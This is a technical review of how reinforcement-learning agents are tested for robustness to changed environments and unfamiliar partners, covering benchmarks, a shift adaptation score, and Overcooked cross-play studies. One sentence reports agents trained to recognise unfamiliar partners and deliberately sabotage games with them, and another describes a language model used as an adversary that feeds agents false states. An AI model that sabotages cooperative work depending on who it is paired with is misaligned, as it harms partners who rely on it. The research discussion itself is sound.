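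These failures also show that an agent can see every object in Overcooked and still respond badly to an unusual arrangement. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes the common view that coordination problems in the game come only from the partner's behaviour, because both players can see the whole kitchen. The study measures its agents by mean reward with new artificial partners, clones and people, so it could miss failures caused by unusual arrangements if they are rare.

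The 2021 results give much weaker support for any general ranking of training methods. Diverse starts are the best candidate for improving robustness to states, but Center Pots is a known exception. The evidence about populations is weaker still, because the results changed with the type of partner and the researchers had no tested explanation. All the evidence comes from one game and one research group, which designed the kitchens, the planner and the tests. An independent team would need to repeat the comparisons with new kitchens and its own tests to find out which effects still appear.

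The tests also give little evidence of how an agent would perform in a new kitchen, because each agent was tested where it had trained. An agent could pass every test in the 2021 suite and still be unable to cook if someone moved the stove. Zhang and colleagues compared several later methods that also train for one kitchen at a time, and found that all of them failed in 100 unfamiliar kitchens.

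## Changing one part of the environment at a time

A hand-written test can change the kitchen and the partner together. To find out which change causes a failure, an experimenter can alter one component and leave the others as they were in training. If the score then falls below that of an unaltered run, the change to that component caused the drop.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents single-agent results of this kind alongside its five-component taxonomy. Some come from two published benchmarks, whose designers mostly trained agents under normal conditions, then tested them under altered ones. The rest come from the team's own grid world, where agents kept learning after the change.

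### The same noise in different places

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, mostly in robotics and control. A program called a disruptor can alter what the agent observes, the agent's action before it takes effect, or the environment itself, for example by lengthening a robot's torso or adding wind. These changes can be random or chosen by an adversary, and they can occur at every step or once per episode. One adversary is a large language model that receives the current state and reward and gives the agent a false state.

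One of the tasks is HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward by running. An agent trained with PPO scored 5,751 without disturbance. The table gives the scores that Wibowo and colleagues report for this agent under random noise, with noise size measured by standard deviation.

| Where the noise enters | Noise of 0.10 | Noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, during testing | 901 | 616 |
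| Actions, during testing | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Noise of 0.10 reduced the agent's score by 84 percent when added to its observations and by 34 percent when added to its actions. Noise of 0.10 is a different amount of disturbance in each case, so these results don't show that the agent copes better with disturbed actions. The observations include joint angles and speeds, which vary over different ranges. Noise of 0.10 is large for a quantity that normally varies by 0.2 but small for one that varies by 5.

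The policy can also amplify the noise. HalfCheetah's observation contains 17 numbers, and each action depends on all of them. Suppose a very simple policy computed an action by multiplying each number by 0.5 and adding up the results. Independent noise of 0.10 in every number would then produce noise in the action of

0.5 × √17 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

which is twice as much as adding noise of 0.10 to the action directly. A neural network is more complicated, but it also combines many noisy inputs into each output.

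In Chen and colleagues' library, RobustRLlib, an experimenter can scale the noise in each part of the observation to that part's normal variation. This deals with the difference in units, but two changes of the same relative size can still differ greatly in difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. Blurring changed the images by only 13 percent but cut the model's performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much barely reduced it.

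Comparing the size of a test disturbance with what the agent will meet in use is more useful. For the same robot, Chen and colleagues measured a delay of 83 milliseconds on the real hardware and made it the second of four test levels. An evaluator can then see whether the agent fails at a realistic delay or only at a longer one.

Unlike the other results in the table, the reward results compare different agents. A trained agent whose policy no longer changes does not use the reward, so noise in the reward cannot affect its actions. Wibowo and colleagues therefore had to add the noise during training. The agents trained with noisy rewards did better than the original, but training runs vary by chance, and the researchers do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

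### Colour changes and camera changes

In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied agents that choose their actions from images. They trained each agent in one fixed scene, then tested it without further training in scenes with different colours, lighting, camera positions, layouts or robot bodies. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated robot hand works with a door, a hammer or a pen. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for three of the methods they tested.

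| Method | End of training | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G processes images with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. SGQN learns which pixels matter most for its decisions. VRL3 was the leading method for these tasks but has no special protection against visual changes.

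PIE-G scored highest under hard colour changes and SGQN under hard camera changes, so an evaluator who ran only one of these tests would choose a different agent depending on the test. The two agents scored almost the same on the easy tests. An evaluator who chose by training performance would pick VRL3, which scored zero under both easy and hard colour changes.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that PIE-G learned from its photographs to pick out fine detail, and that SGQN's focus on important pixels helps it track objects' shape and position when the camera moves. Both explanations fit the Adroit results, but the methods also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to remove one feature from a method and check whether its advantage disappears. SGQN also did poorly in driving and indoor navigation, where the camera shows the agent's viewpoint but not its body. Its advantage when the camera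 moves may therefore apply only to tasks where the robot is in view.

The figures for the end of training are approximate. Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves with a digitising tool and averaged the last tenth of training. They used these figures to calculate each method's relative loss:

loss = (training score − test score) / training score

For PIE-G with hard colour changes, this gives (86 − 60)/86, or about 30 percent. If the true training score were 80, the loss would be 25 percent. The test scores do not depend on the curves, so an error of this size would not remove the contrast between PIE-G and SGQN.

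A small relative loss can also be misleading. In the driving tasks, an older method called DrQ never lost more than 58 percent of its training score, while every other method lost more than 85 percent in at least one condition. Wibowo and colleagues take this as a sign of greater consistency. But DrQ's training score was only about 38, while most of the others scored around 90. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to choose its actions in much the same way whatever the image showed. Such an agent would lose little when the view changes, even if it drove badly.

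The driving results also show that a component can be too broad a category for a claim about robustness. In the taxonomy, new weather and new road layouts are both changes to the initial state. A method called SVEA scored 98 in mildly different weather, slightly above its training score of about 90, but only 3.3 on roads with tunnels, roundabouts and narrow lanes. The claim that SVEA is robust to changes in the initial state would therefore be true only for the weather test.

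### A change during training

Wibowo and colleagues ran an experiment that altered each of the five components in the same environment while agents were still learning. They had found no earlier experiment that did this. The environment is a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a goal. The agent sees only the squares around it, and at each step it moves one square or stays where it is.

They trained agents with three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play with the current policy. Each algorithm had five independent runs per condition. After 250 episodes, the experimenters made one of the changes below, and the agents continued learning for another 150 episodes. In a further set of runs, the experimenters left the environment unchanged.

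| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts along the bottom edge | It starts along the right edge |
| Observation | The agent sees its surroundings correctly | The view is displaced by one square in both directions |
| Policy implementation | Action scores have full precision | Action scores are rounded |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one square per step |
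| Reward | Step −0.0001, obstacle −10, goal +10 | Step −0.1, obstacle −1, goal +1 |

DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, the change that harmed PPO most. DQN reached the goal in 96 percent of episodes before the change, averaged 80 percent after it, and finished at 91 percent. PPO fell from 73 percent to an average of 46 and finished at 40. With the displaced view, DQN fell from 96 percent to an average of 44, while PPO rose slightly, from 73 to 76.

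PPO's rise does not mean that the displaced view helped it. PPO was still improving when the change came and would probably have improved more without it. The right comparison is with the runs that had no change. DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.687 in those runs and 0.616 in the runs with moving obstacles. The first 250 episodes were the same in both, so the difference over the last 150 was

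(0.687 − 0.616) × 400/150 ≈ 0.19

The moving obstacles therefore reduced DQN's performance by about 19 percentage points, not the 15 you would get by comparing its own results before and after.

DQN had also nearly mastered the task before the change, while PPO had not, so PPO's difficulty with moving obstacles may come partly from having learned less. The experimenters could check this by changing the environment for each algorithm when it first reaches a set success rate, the same for both.

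Comparisons between components are less informative because there is no common scale for comparing a displacement of one square with a given amount of rounding. The reward change is a special case because it can alter what the agent should do. The reward for reaching the goal equaled the penalty for 100,000 steps before the change, but only ten steps afterwards. If standing still avoids the step penalty, an agent far from the goal would now get the most reward by staying where it is, but this would count as a failure in the success rate.

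### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine an agent's performance before and after a change into a shift adaptation score, or SAS. They first rescale performance so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 is the best. The score then uses six quantities:

- Z_pre and Z_post are the average performance in a period before the change and a period after it.
- Z_min is the lowest performance after the change, and Z_end is the performance at the end of the second period.
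- H is the length of the second period, and T is the time from the change until the agent, having passed its lowest point, reaches a chosen target. If it never reaches the target, T = H. If its performance never falls below Z_pre, or never falls below the target, T = 0.

The first step adjusts the average after the change towards the average before it:

Z_final = Z_post + (1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post) × (Z_pre − Z_post)

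The second step combines this with the final performance and divides by a penalty for slow recovery:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) × (1 − Z_end)]

Suppose an agent averages 0.8 before the change and 0.6 after it. It falls as low as 0.3, ends at 0.7 and never reaches the target, so T/H = 1. Then

Z_final = 0.6 + (0.4/1.4) × 0.2 ≈ 0.657

SAS = √(0.657 × 0.7) / [1 + 1 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.3] ≈ 0.678/1.18 ≈ 0.57

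An agent whose performance stays at 0.57 despite the change also scores 0.57. The score therefore doesn't distinguish this steady but mediocre agent from the first, which is capable but fragile. A designer would need to do different things to improve them.

The formula can also give an agent a higher score for doing worse. If the agent in the example had fallen to 0.1 instead of 0.3, with the same averages and final performance, its score would rise to 0.61. This happens because the penalty shrinks as the agent recovers more from its lowest point, and an agent that falls further has more to recover. Starting higher has a similar effect. With Z_pre at 1.0 instead of 0.8, the agent would have lost twice as much performance, but its score would be 0.60. For a robot that can injure someone when it performs badly, the lowest performance matters more than the recovery.

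The table gives the average scores in the grid world, where the recovery target was a success rate of 0.9.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

No algorithm performs best in every row. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the ranking within a row is often uncertain. The large gap under changed dynamics is better evidence of a real difference between algorithms than the narrow gap under changed policy implementation.

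Agents can also get similar scores when one is improving and the other is getting worse. DQN with rounded action scores got 0.756 while its success rate was falling, ending at 0.77, and PPO with a displaced view got 0.733 while its success rate was rising, ending at 0.90. The fixed target also puts PPO at a disadvantage. PPO succeeded in only 73 percent of episodes before the change, so a PPO agent whose success rate fell and then returned to exactly that level would still count as not having recovered.

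Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting the separate measurements beside the score. They also report the immediate effect of each change, but their smoothing hides most of it. The success rate at any moment is an average over the last 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most 1/50, or 0.02. DQN's immediate drop after its starting position changed was exactly 0.02, the largest the measure allows, so all five runs must have failed in the first episode after the change. The smoothing also makes recovery look slower than it is. If the average had fallen to zero, an agent that then succeeded every time would need 45 episodes to bring it back to 0.9.

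A single performance score can also leave out harm done during a task. In one simulated RobustRLlib task, a robot arm has to open a drawer without straining its joints. Under altered conditions, two methods each opened the drawer in about 99.6 percent of attempts, but one kept the strain within its limit in 84 percent of episodes and the other never did.

### Larger and combined changes

Chen and colleagues compared 14 algorithms designed for robustness with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions. They measured performance on a scale where 0 usually matches an agent that acts at random and 100 matches a capable reference agent. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, and both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. Testing at only one strength could therefore make a robust method's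 advantage look larger or smaller than it is at other strengths.

Part of the lead under mild changes may come from training under similar conditions. One of the robust methods, DR-SAC, trains in simulations whose physical properties vary at random. For the three running and hopping robots, it trained with gravity up to 10 percent above or below normal. The mildest gravity tests used those two limits, so they did not go beyond its training conditions.

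A method's purpose also did not reliably predict where it would do best. ATLA-SA, which trains an agent against an adversary that distorts its observations, led the online methods (those that learn by interacting with the environment) both when observations were altered and when actions were. Some of this lead could come from memory or longer training rather than the adversary, since ATLA-SA uses a recurrent network with a history of 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

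Testing changes one at a time leaves out their combinations. Five components can change in 31 combinations, only five of which involve a single component. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online algorithm and their strongest offline one, which learned from fixed recordings, on a hopping robot and on an arm that pushes an object. They combined changes such as altered weights and motor strengths, noise and delays. The combinations lowered scores more than any single change did and left both algorithms below half of their normal scores.

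This does not prove that the changes make each other worse, because separate losses would also produce a larger total. Suppose one change alone leaves an agent with 80 percent of its score and another leaves it with 70 percent. If the two act independently, together they should leave about 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. A result well below that would suggest an interaction. For example, a robot may recover from a push only if its commands take effect promptly, so it can pass separate tests with pushes and short delays but fall over when both occur together.

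### Environments with a partner

Gu and colleagues' benchmark includes tasks with several agents. In one group, the agents each control part of the same robot's body, and the suggested disturbances are a faulty leg or noise in the system. In another task, a second robot arm obstructs the first as it tries to open a door. An agent could cope with both kinds of disturbance and still be unable to work with a human cook who always uses the bottom pot, because that cook is neither faulty nor hostile.

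Adding noise to a familiar partner's actions does not give the agent practice with a partner who has a different plan. If a partner who prefers the top pot acts at random on one step in ten, it still brings most of its onions to the top pot, so the agent sees the same plan carried out less accurately.

A partner also makes it harder to change only one thing. Even if its policy is fixed, the partner may behave differently when the kitchen changes. Suppose an agent and a behaviour clone normally serve ten soups, six by the agent and four by the clone. If the experimenter scatters dishes on the counters and the clone gets stuck and serves none, the team's score falls by 40 percent even though the agent still serves six.

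Wibowo and colleagues note that the component a partner's change belongs to depends on the point of view. If the analyst treats both cooks as one system with a joint policy, a partner who learns new habits only changes the parameters of that policy. On this view, no shift has occurred, even if the team can no longer serve soup.

People also complicate the adaptation score, which requires a period before the change and a period after it in which nothing else changes. A person who joins the kitchen starts adjusting to the agent within a few games, and the agent may be adjusting to the person at the same time. If the team's score recovers, the agent may have learned to work with the person, or the person may have learned to stay out of its way.

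## Separating unfamiliar states from unfamiliar partners

A new partner can require a different response in a state the agent knows, or lead the agent into states it has never seen. For example, an agent might freeze when a new partner leaves onions on every counter. If it would also freeze when a copy of itself left them there, the cause is a lack of robustness to unfamiliar states, even though the failure appeared with a new partner.

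Let d(s | ρ) be the share of time steps that the agent spends in state s when its partner follows policy ρ, and let q(s, ρ) be the chance that it acts well in that state with that partner. Its overall rate of good actions is

Q(ρ) = Σₛ d(s | ρ) q(s, ρ)

A new partner can change how often an agent is in each state (d), how well it acts there (q), or both. Suppose an agent acts well 95 percent of the time in familiar states and 40 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones, whoever its partner is. With its training partner, 2 percent of steps are in unfamiliar states, so the overall share of steps on which it acts well is Q = 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 0.94. With a new partner, half the steps are in unfamiliar states, and Q falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.68. Another agent might stay in familiar states but also fall to 0.68 because its habits clash with its new partner's. Practice in more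 states would help only the first agent.

### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers often measure the effect of a new partner by training several agents with the same method but different random seeds, then pairing them with each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) named this procedure cross-play. With ten agents, the scores fill a ten-by-ten grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average of the diagonal scores minus the average of the other scores.

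A large gap can suggest that each training run produced its own convention, an arbitrary shared habit that works only if both players follow it. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points out two other possible causes. Some training runs may have produced poor policies, or the agents may have compatible plans but fail when small differences in movement or timing lead them into unfamiliar states.

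### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game to show that agents can fail with new partners when they have no convention to agree on. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, and one of 2N light bulbs comes on where Bob can see it. If a is the number of the button, counting from 0, and p is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, the bulb that lights is number

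2a + p

Button 3 therefore lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Whichever button Alice presses, an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog. A correct guess earns both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10.

The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play. Each pair succeeded together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs because they had overfitted to particular buttons. If Alice always presses button 3, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7. A new Alice who presses button 0 shows him bulb 0 or 1, and he has learned nothing about either. If he guesses correctly half the time, he averages zero points.

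The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw all the bulbs in training and got a perfect score with every partner. Bob's task requires state robustness, because bulb 6 means a cat no matter who pressed the button. But the ordinary Bobs' weakness appeared only when the researchers changed their partners.

A small change to the wiring would create a coordination problem. If button a lit bulb a for both animals, the bulb would show only which button Alice had pressed. One pair could agree that button 3 means a cat and button 5 means a dog, but another pair might use the opposite code. Bob could practise with every bulb and still not know which code a new Alice was using.

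### Training from other agents' states

To find out whether Overcooked agents fail for the same reason as Bob, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play in each of the five original kitchens. They then trained ten more with a method they call state augmentation, which repeats these steps ten times:

1. The agents play games in every pairing, and the researchers save every tenth state.
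2. Each agent trains in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.

Both groups trained for the same total number of time steps. The augmented agents never trained with one another, but they practised from positions reached in games between them. Knott and colleagues tested a similar method in 2021, called diverse starts, which used states from human games. Gessler and colleagues used feedforward networks for this experiment, so memory cannot explain any improvement.

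| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

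The gap shrank substantially in three kitchens, and the other two had almost no gap to begin with. Complete failures also disappeared. In Forced Coordination, some ordinary pairs had averaged less than one soup per game, although every agent cooked well with a copy of itself.

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the gap in Overcooked comes largely from poor state coverage, meaning that the agents had trained on too few of the states they would meet. They therefore consider the original game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with a new partner without practicing together first.

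### How much state coverage explains

The evidence is clearest in Forced Coordination. When paired with copies of themselves, the augmented agents did no better than the ordinary agents, but their cross-play score was 55 points higher and the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores was 87 percent smaller. A general improvement in cooking skill would probably have raised the self-play score too.

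The Coordination Ring result is harder to interpret. Cross-play scores more than doubled, and the augmented agents did nearly as well with unfamiliar partners as the ordinary agents had done with copies of themselves. But self-play scores also rose by 55 points, so the gap shrank by only 40 percent. Some augmented agents had found more efficient ways to cook, worth about 300 points, and part of the cross-play improvement may come from this extra skill.

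Differences in skill can also produce a gap, even without unfamiliar states or clashing habits. Suppose seven agents score 300 when paired with copies of themselves, three score 200, and a mixed pair works at the slower agent's pace and scores 200. The self-play average is 270. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain two fast agents, so the cross-play average is (21 × 300 + 24 × 200)/45 ≈ 247. The gap is 23 points, about a third of the 71-point gap that remained in Coordination Ring.

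The rest could come from states the method missed or from mismatched conventions. Gessler and colleagues suspect the ring has two equally good strategies. If one cook travels clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they may keep meeting head-on even when every state they reach is familiar to both.

The saved states also contain traces of the other agents' habits. If one agent always uses the bottom pot, that pot will often be half full in states saved from its games, so the other agents practise finishing soups there. This makes them more robust to unfamiliar states, but it also prepares them for that particular agent, one of the nine partners they will meet in the cross-play test. Sharing the same collection of starting states could also make all ten agents' habits more alike. Gessler and colleagues argue that the agents could not form shared conventions because they never trained together.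 Training separately rules out direct agreement, but the agents could still influence each other indirectly through the saved states.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents trained to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play. When observations differed between self-play and cross-play, the agents could infer which kind of partner they had and sabotage the game with unfamiliar partners.

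A stronger version of the experiment would train two groups of ten agents, give each group its own collection of saved states, and pair agents across the groups. If these pairs scored as well as pairs within a group, the traces would matter little. Another useful control would start training games from states reached by random play, which would add variety without showing the agents one another's habits.

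### Different gaps in the same kitchens

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also trained ordinary self-play agents in the original kitchens and found much larger gaps. In Cramped Room, the gap was 66 points instead of 2. In Forced Coordination, it was 190 instead of 61, because cross-play averaged only 10 points.

Both teams used a version of PPO, but Kang and colleagues trained for 30 million steps and Gessler and colleagues for 10 million. The entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, could also matter. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that this coefficient greatly affects cross-play scores in Overcooked and two other games. The gap therefore depends on the training method and its settings as well as on the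 kitchen.

Some tasks show almost no gap between performance with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suggest that agents have few ways to differ in kitchens with few good strategies, and the same may be true of driving.

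Kang and colleagues tried to close the gap with more varied partners. They penalized these partners for coming close to particular states, which made them find other ways to do the task. The main agent then trained with these partners and with copies of itself. In Coordination Ring, it scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play, so even highly skilled agents can avoid a large gap there.

This result does not show whether the varied partners or the varied states produced it, because a partner who takes another route also leads the agent into other states. State augmentation separates the two effects better, since the agent always trains with a copy of itself. In Counter Circuit, Kang and colleagues' agents scored 168 in cross-play, but only 38 when the researchers removed the state-avoiding partners from training.

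A small gap can also be misleading. In the same kitchen, agents trained with MEP, which uses a deliberately varied population of partners, scored 87 in self-play and 83 in cross-play, a gap of only 4 points. Kang and colleagues' agents had a gap of 78 but scored twice as high in cross-play. The cross-play score therefore matters more than the gap when choosing an agent to work with new partners.

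Even a high cross-play score is weak evidence of how an agent will perform with partners unlike those in the test. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents from the 2019 Overcooked study in Cramped Room and put plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. These were not the agents that had almost no gap in this kitchen, but cross-play could miss this kind of failure. If all ten agents keep the counters clear, none of them will encounter a cluttered kitchen. Gessler and colleagues accept that the original game can still be a hard test when partners vary more widely in skill and strategy.

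### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which state coverage should not be enough. In their experiments, each cook starts in a random position and sees only two squares in every direction. The correct soup needs three of one ingredient or three of another, and only one cook can see the display that shows which. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, the other cook could alternate between the two soups without learning which was correct.

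The new kitchens give the cooks different ways to share the recipe:

- **Grounded Coordination.** The informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner, but this costs points.
- **Test Time.** There is no button, but the cooks receive a signal when they deliver a correct soup. They can use it to work out during the game what each other's actions mean.
- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor a delivery signal. The uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

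Each kind has a simple kitchen and a more complex one. The agents in these experiments had recurrent networks.

The researchers also tested other-play, a training method from the 2020 paper. It randomly swaps the two ingredients in each agent's view during training, so a code that gives an ingredient an arbitrary meaning stops working. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: cross-play | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Other-play: cross-play |
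|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 156 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 165 | −16 | −9 |
| Test Time Simple | −81 | 161 | −55 | −3 |
| Test Time Wide | −30 | 137 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 170 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 192 | 60 | 62 |

In Test Time Simple, the augmented agents scored 161 with their own copies and −55 with each other, which means they delivered almost three more wrong soups than correct ones per game. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents use private codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and repeatedly deliver the wrong recipe when a new partner didn't share the code. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so a cook who misreads the signal and never reconsiders can repeat the mistake many times.

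Two strangers with memory could do much better. Suppose the informed cook uses one signal for each recipe, and its partner guesses what the first signal means. If the guess is wrong, they lose 20 points and the time to earn another 20, but the partner now knows the code. Since a right guess loses nothing and half of the guesses are right, they score on average only 20 points less over the whole game than a pair that knew the code from the start.

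State augmentation gives the agents little chance to learn how to work out a new code, because an agent that trains with a copy of itself can use the same code in every game. When a training game starts from a saved state, the agents also have no memory of the earlier signals and deliveries. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of saved partners, raised the cross-play score in this kitchen only to 6.

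### The Demo Cook results

In Demo Cook Simple, by contrast, state augmentation raised cross-play from 36 to 112, while self-play barely changed, from 172 to 170. The gap between them shrank by 57 percent, about as much as in the original Counter Circuit. State coverage therefore explains much of the failure even in a kitchen designed to test something harder.

This makes sense if the kitchen works like the Button Game. When any partner who knows the recipe brings onions to the pot, the soup needs onions. The agent needs no private code, but it has to recognise this evidence from positions it did not see in self-play. In Demo Cook Wide, augmentation raised cross-play only from 40 to 60, so the explanation may not extend to more complex kitchens.

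Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that the form of an agent's observations also affects how well it works with new partners. Gessler and colleagues had placed each cook's limited view inside a fixed map of the kitchen, with zeros for everything out of sight, while Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the cook. With the centred view, other-play agents in Demo Cook Simple scored 117 in cross-play, compared with 47 in the earlier study. The studies differ in other ways, but Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to the new view, because agents with the original one developed extra habits tied to fixed positions. An agent can therefore fail with a new partner because it has learned where events usually happen rather than what they mean.

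The same team built a card game in which knowing every state is not enough to coordinate. Two players have to choose the same card out of five. Self-play agents always succeeded with their training partners but matched strangers only one time in five, the rate expected by chance. With other-play, the team shuffled the cards' positions and colours separately for each player, which prevented rules such as "always pick green" but left the players no way to agree. These agents did no better than chance even with their training partners.

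Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which cards its partner's network weighted most heavily. They also trained each agent to attend to the objects its partner would focus on next. Agents that had not trained together now chose the same card 82 percent of the time. The signal worked because it gave each player information about its current partner. In Demo Cook Simple, the method raised the cross-play score from 117 to 132. The team tested it only with artificial partners, and human partners have no such network to observe.

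### Deciding which category a failure belongs to

A test with a new partner isn't automatically a test of robustness to partners. The scheme of Knott and colleagues puts three of the situations above into these categories:

| Situation | Does the right response depend on the partner? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sees bulb 6 in the Button Game | No, it means a cat with any Alice | State robustness |
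| The informed partner brings onions to the pot in Demo Cook | No, if every partner follows the recipe | State robustness |
| The partner gives a private signal in Test Time | Yes, and earlier deliveries show what it means | Agent robustness with memory |

The Demo Cook label would change if some partners often picked up the wrong ingredient. The agent should then give less weight to what those partners carry, and it may need to remember their past mistakes.

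To find out whether an agent can learn a new partner's code, an evaluator has to change the code, because a high self-play score in a Test Time kitchen does not show this ability. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent and feedforward agents in 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens and found no significant self-play advantage for memory in any of them. In nine of the kitchens, one cook's past observations and actions helped predict the other's actions, but a fixed code can produce such a link without much memory.

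When an agent fails in cross-play, an evaluator can look for the cause by replaying the game with a different partner from a state shortly before the failure. A scripted partner that can act sensibly from any state, such as the planner Knott and colleagues designed, would be better for this than a copy of the agent, which may handle an unfamiliar state just as badly. If the agent still fails at a task it could finish alone, the state is probably the problem. If it succeeds, the original partner's later behaviour probably contributed to the failure.

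For a feedforward agent, any difference must come from what the partner does after the restart. For a recurrent agent, the evaluator should run the replay both with the hidden state from the original game and with an empty one. If the agent fails only with the original hidden state, the failure comes from what it carried over from earlier in the game.

The reverse test pairs the agent with a new partner in a familiar state. It has to be short, because the partner may lead the agent into unfamiliar states within a few steps. Unit tests with tight time limits work better here than full cross-play games, where the two kinds of shift can mix over hundreds of steps.

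## Testing with unseen and adversarial partners

The value of testing an agent with a new partner depends on the partner. Researchers get evaluation partners from several sources, each of which covers only some kinds of behaviour. If the partners resemble those the agent trained with, it may score well largely because it has practised with similar partners.

### Sources of evaluation partners

The table lists the main sources. A checkpoint is a copy of an agent saved partway through its training.

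| Source | Behaviour it covers | How overlap can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained agents | Skilled play with different habits | One method tends to produce similar partners for training and testing |
| Earlier checkpoints | Beginners and half-trained players | The agent may have practised with the same kind of clumsiness |
| Scripted policies | The habits that the programmer wrote down | The developer may train with the same script under other settings |
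| Biased policies | Players with a preference, such as always fetching dishes | The training partners may have had similar preferences |
| Human models | Ordinary play close to the recordings | Clones used for training and testing share the same flaws |
| People | Real habits, mistakes and adjustments | Usually none, though people who adapt to the agent also raise its score |

An agent has never trained with held-out partners, but they may still behave like the partners it did train with. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two pools of self-play agents with different random seeds and found them similar, so training with one pool prepares an agent for a test with the other.

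Another option is to pair agents from different training methods, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play. Here too, an agent's test partners may include its own training partners, or even a copy of itself. If the evaluator removes those partners for that agent only, the methods are no longer tested with the same partners. Wang and colleagues consider it unfair either to keep the overlapping partners or to remove them for one agent only.

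### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and later studies still use it as a baseline. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each with a different random seed.
2. Save each agent before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
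3. Train a new agent with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

"Collaborating with Humans without Human Data" (Strouse et al., 2021) tests a Fictitious Co-Play agent in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agent was trained with a population of self-play agents and earlier checkpoints of those agents. It was then tested with a behaviour clone of human players, with held-out self-play agents that varied in seed, network and training time, and with untrained agents. The paper also tests a version trained without the earlier checkpoints. Each pairing is scored by the average number of soups delivered per game.

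| Test partner | All checkpoints | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

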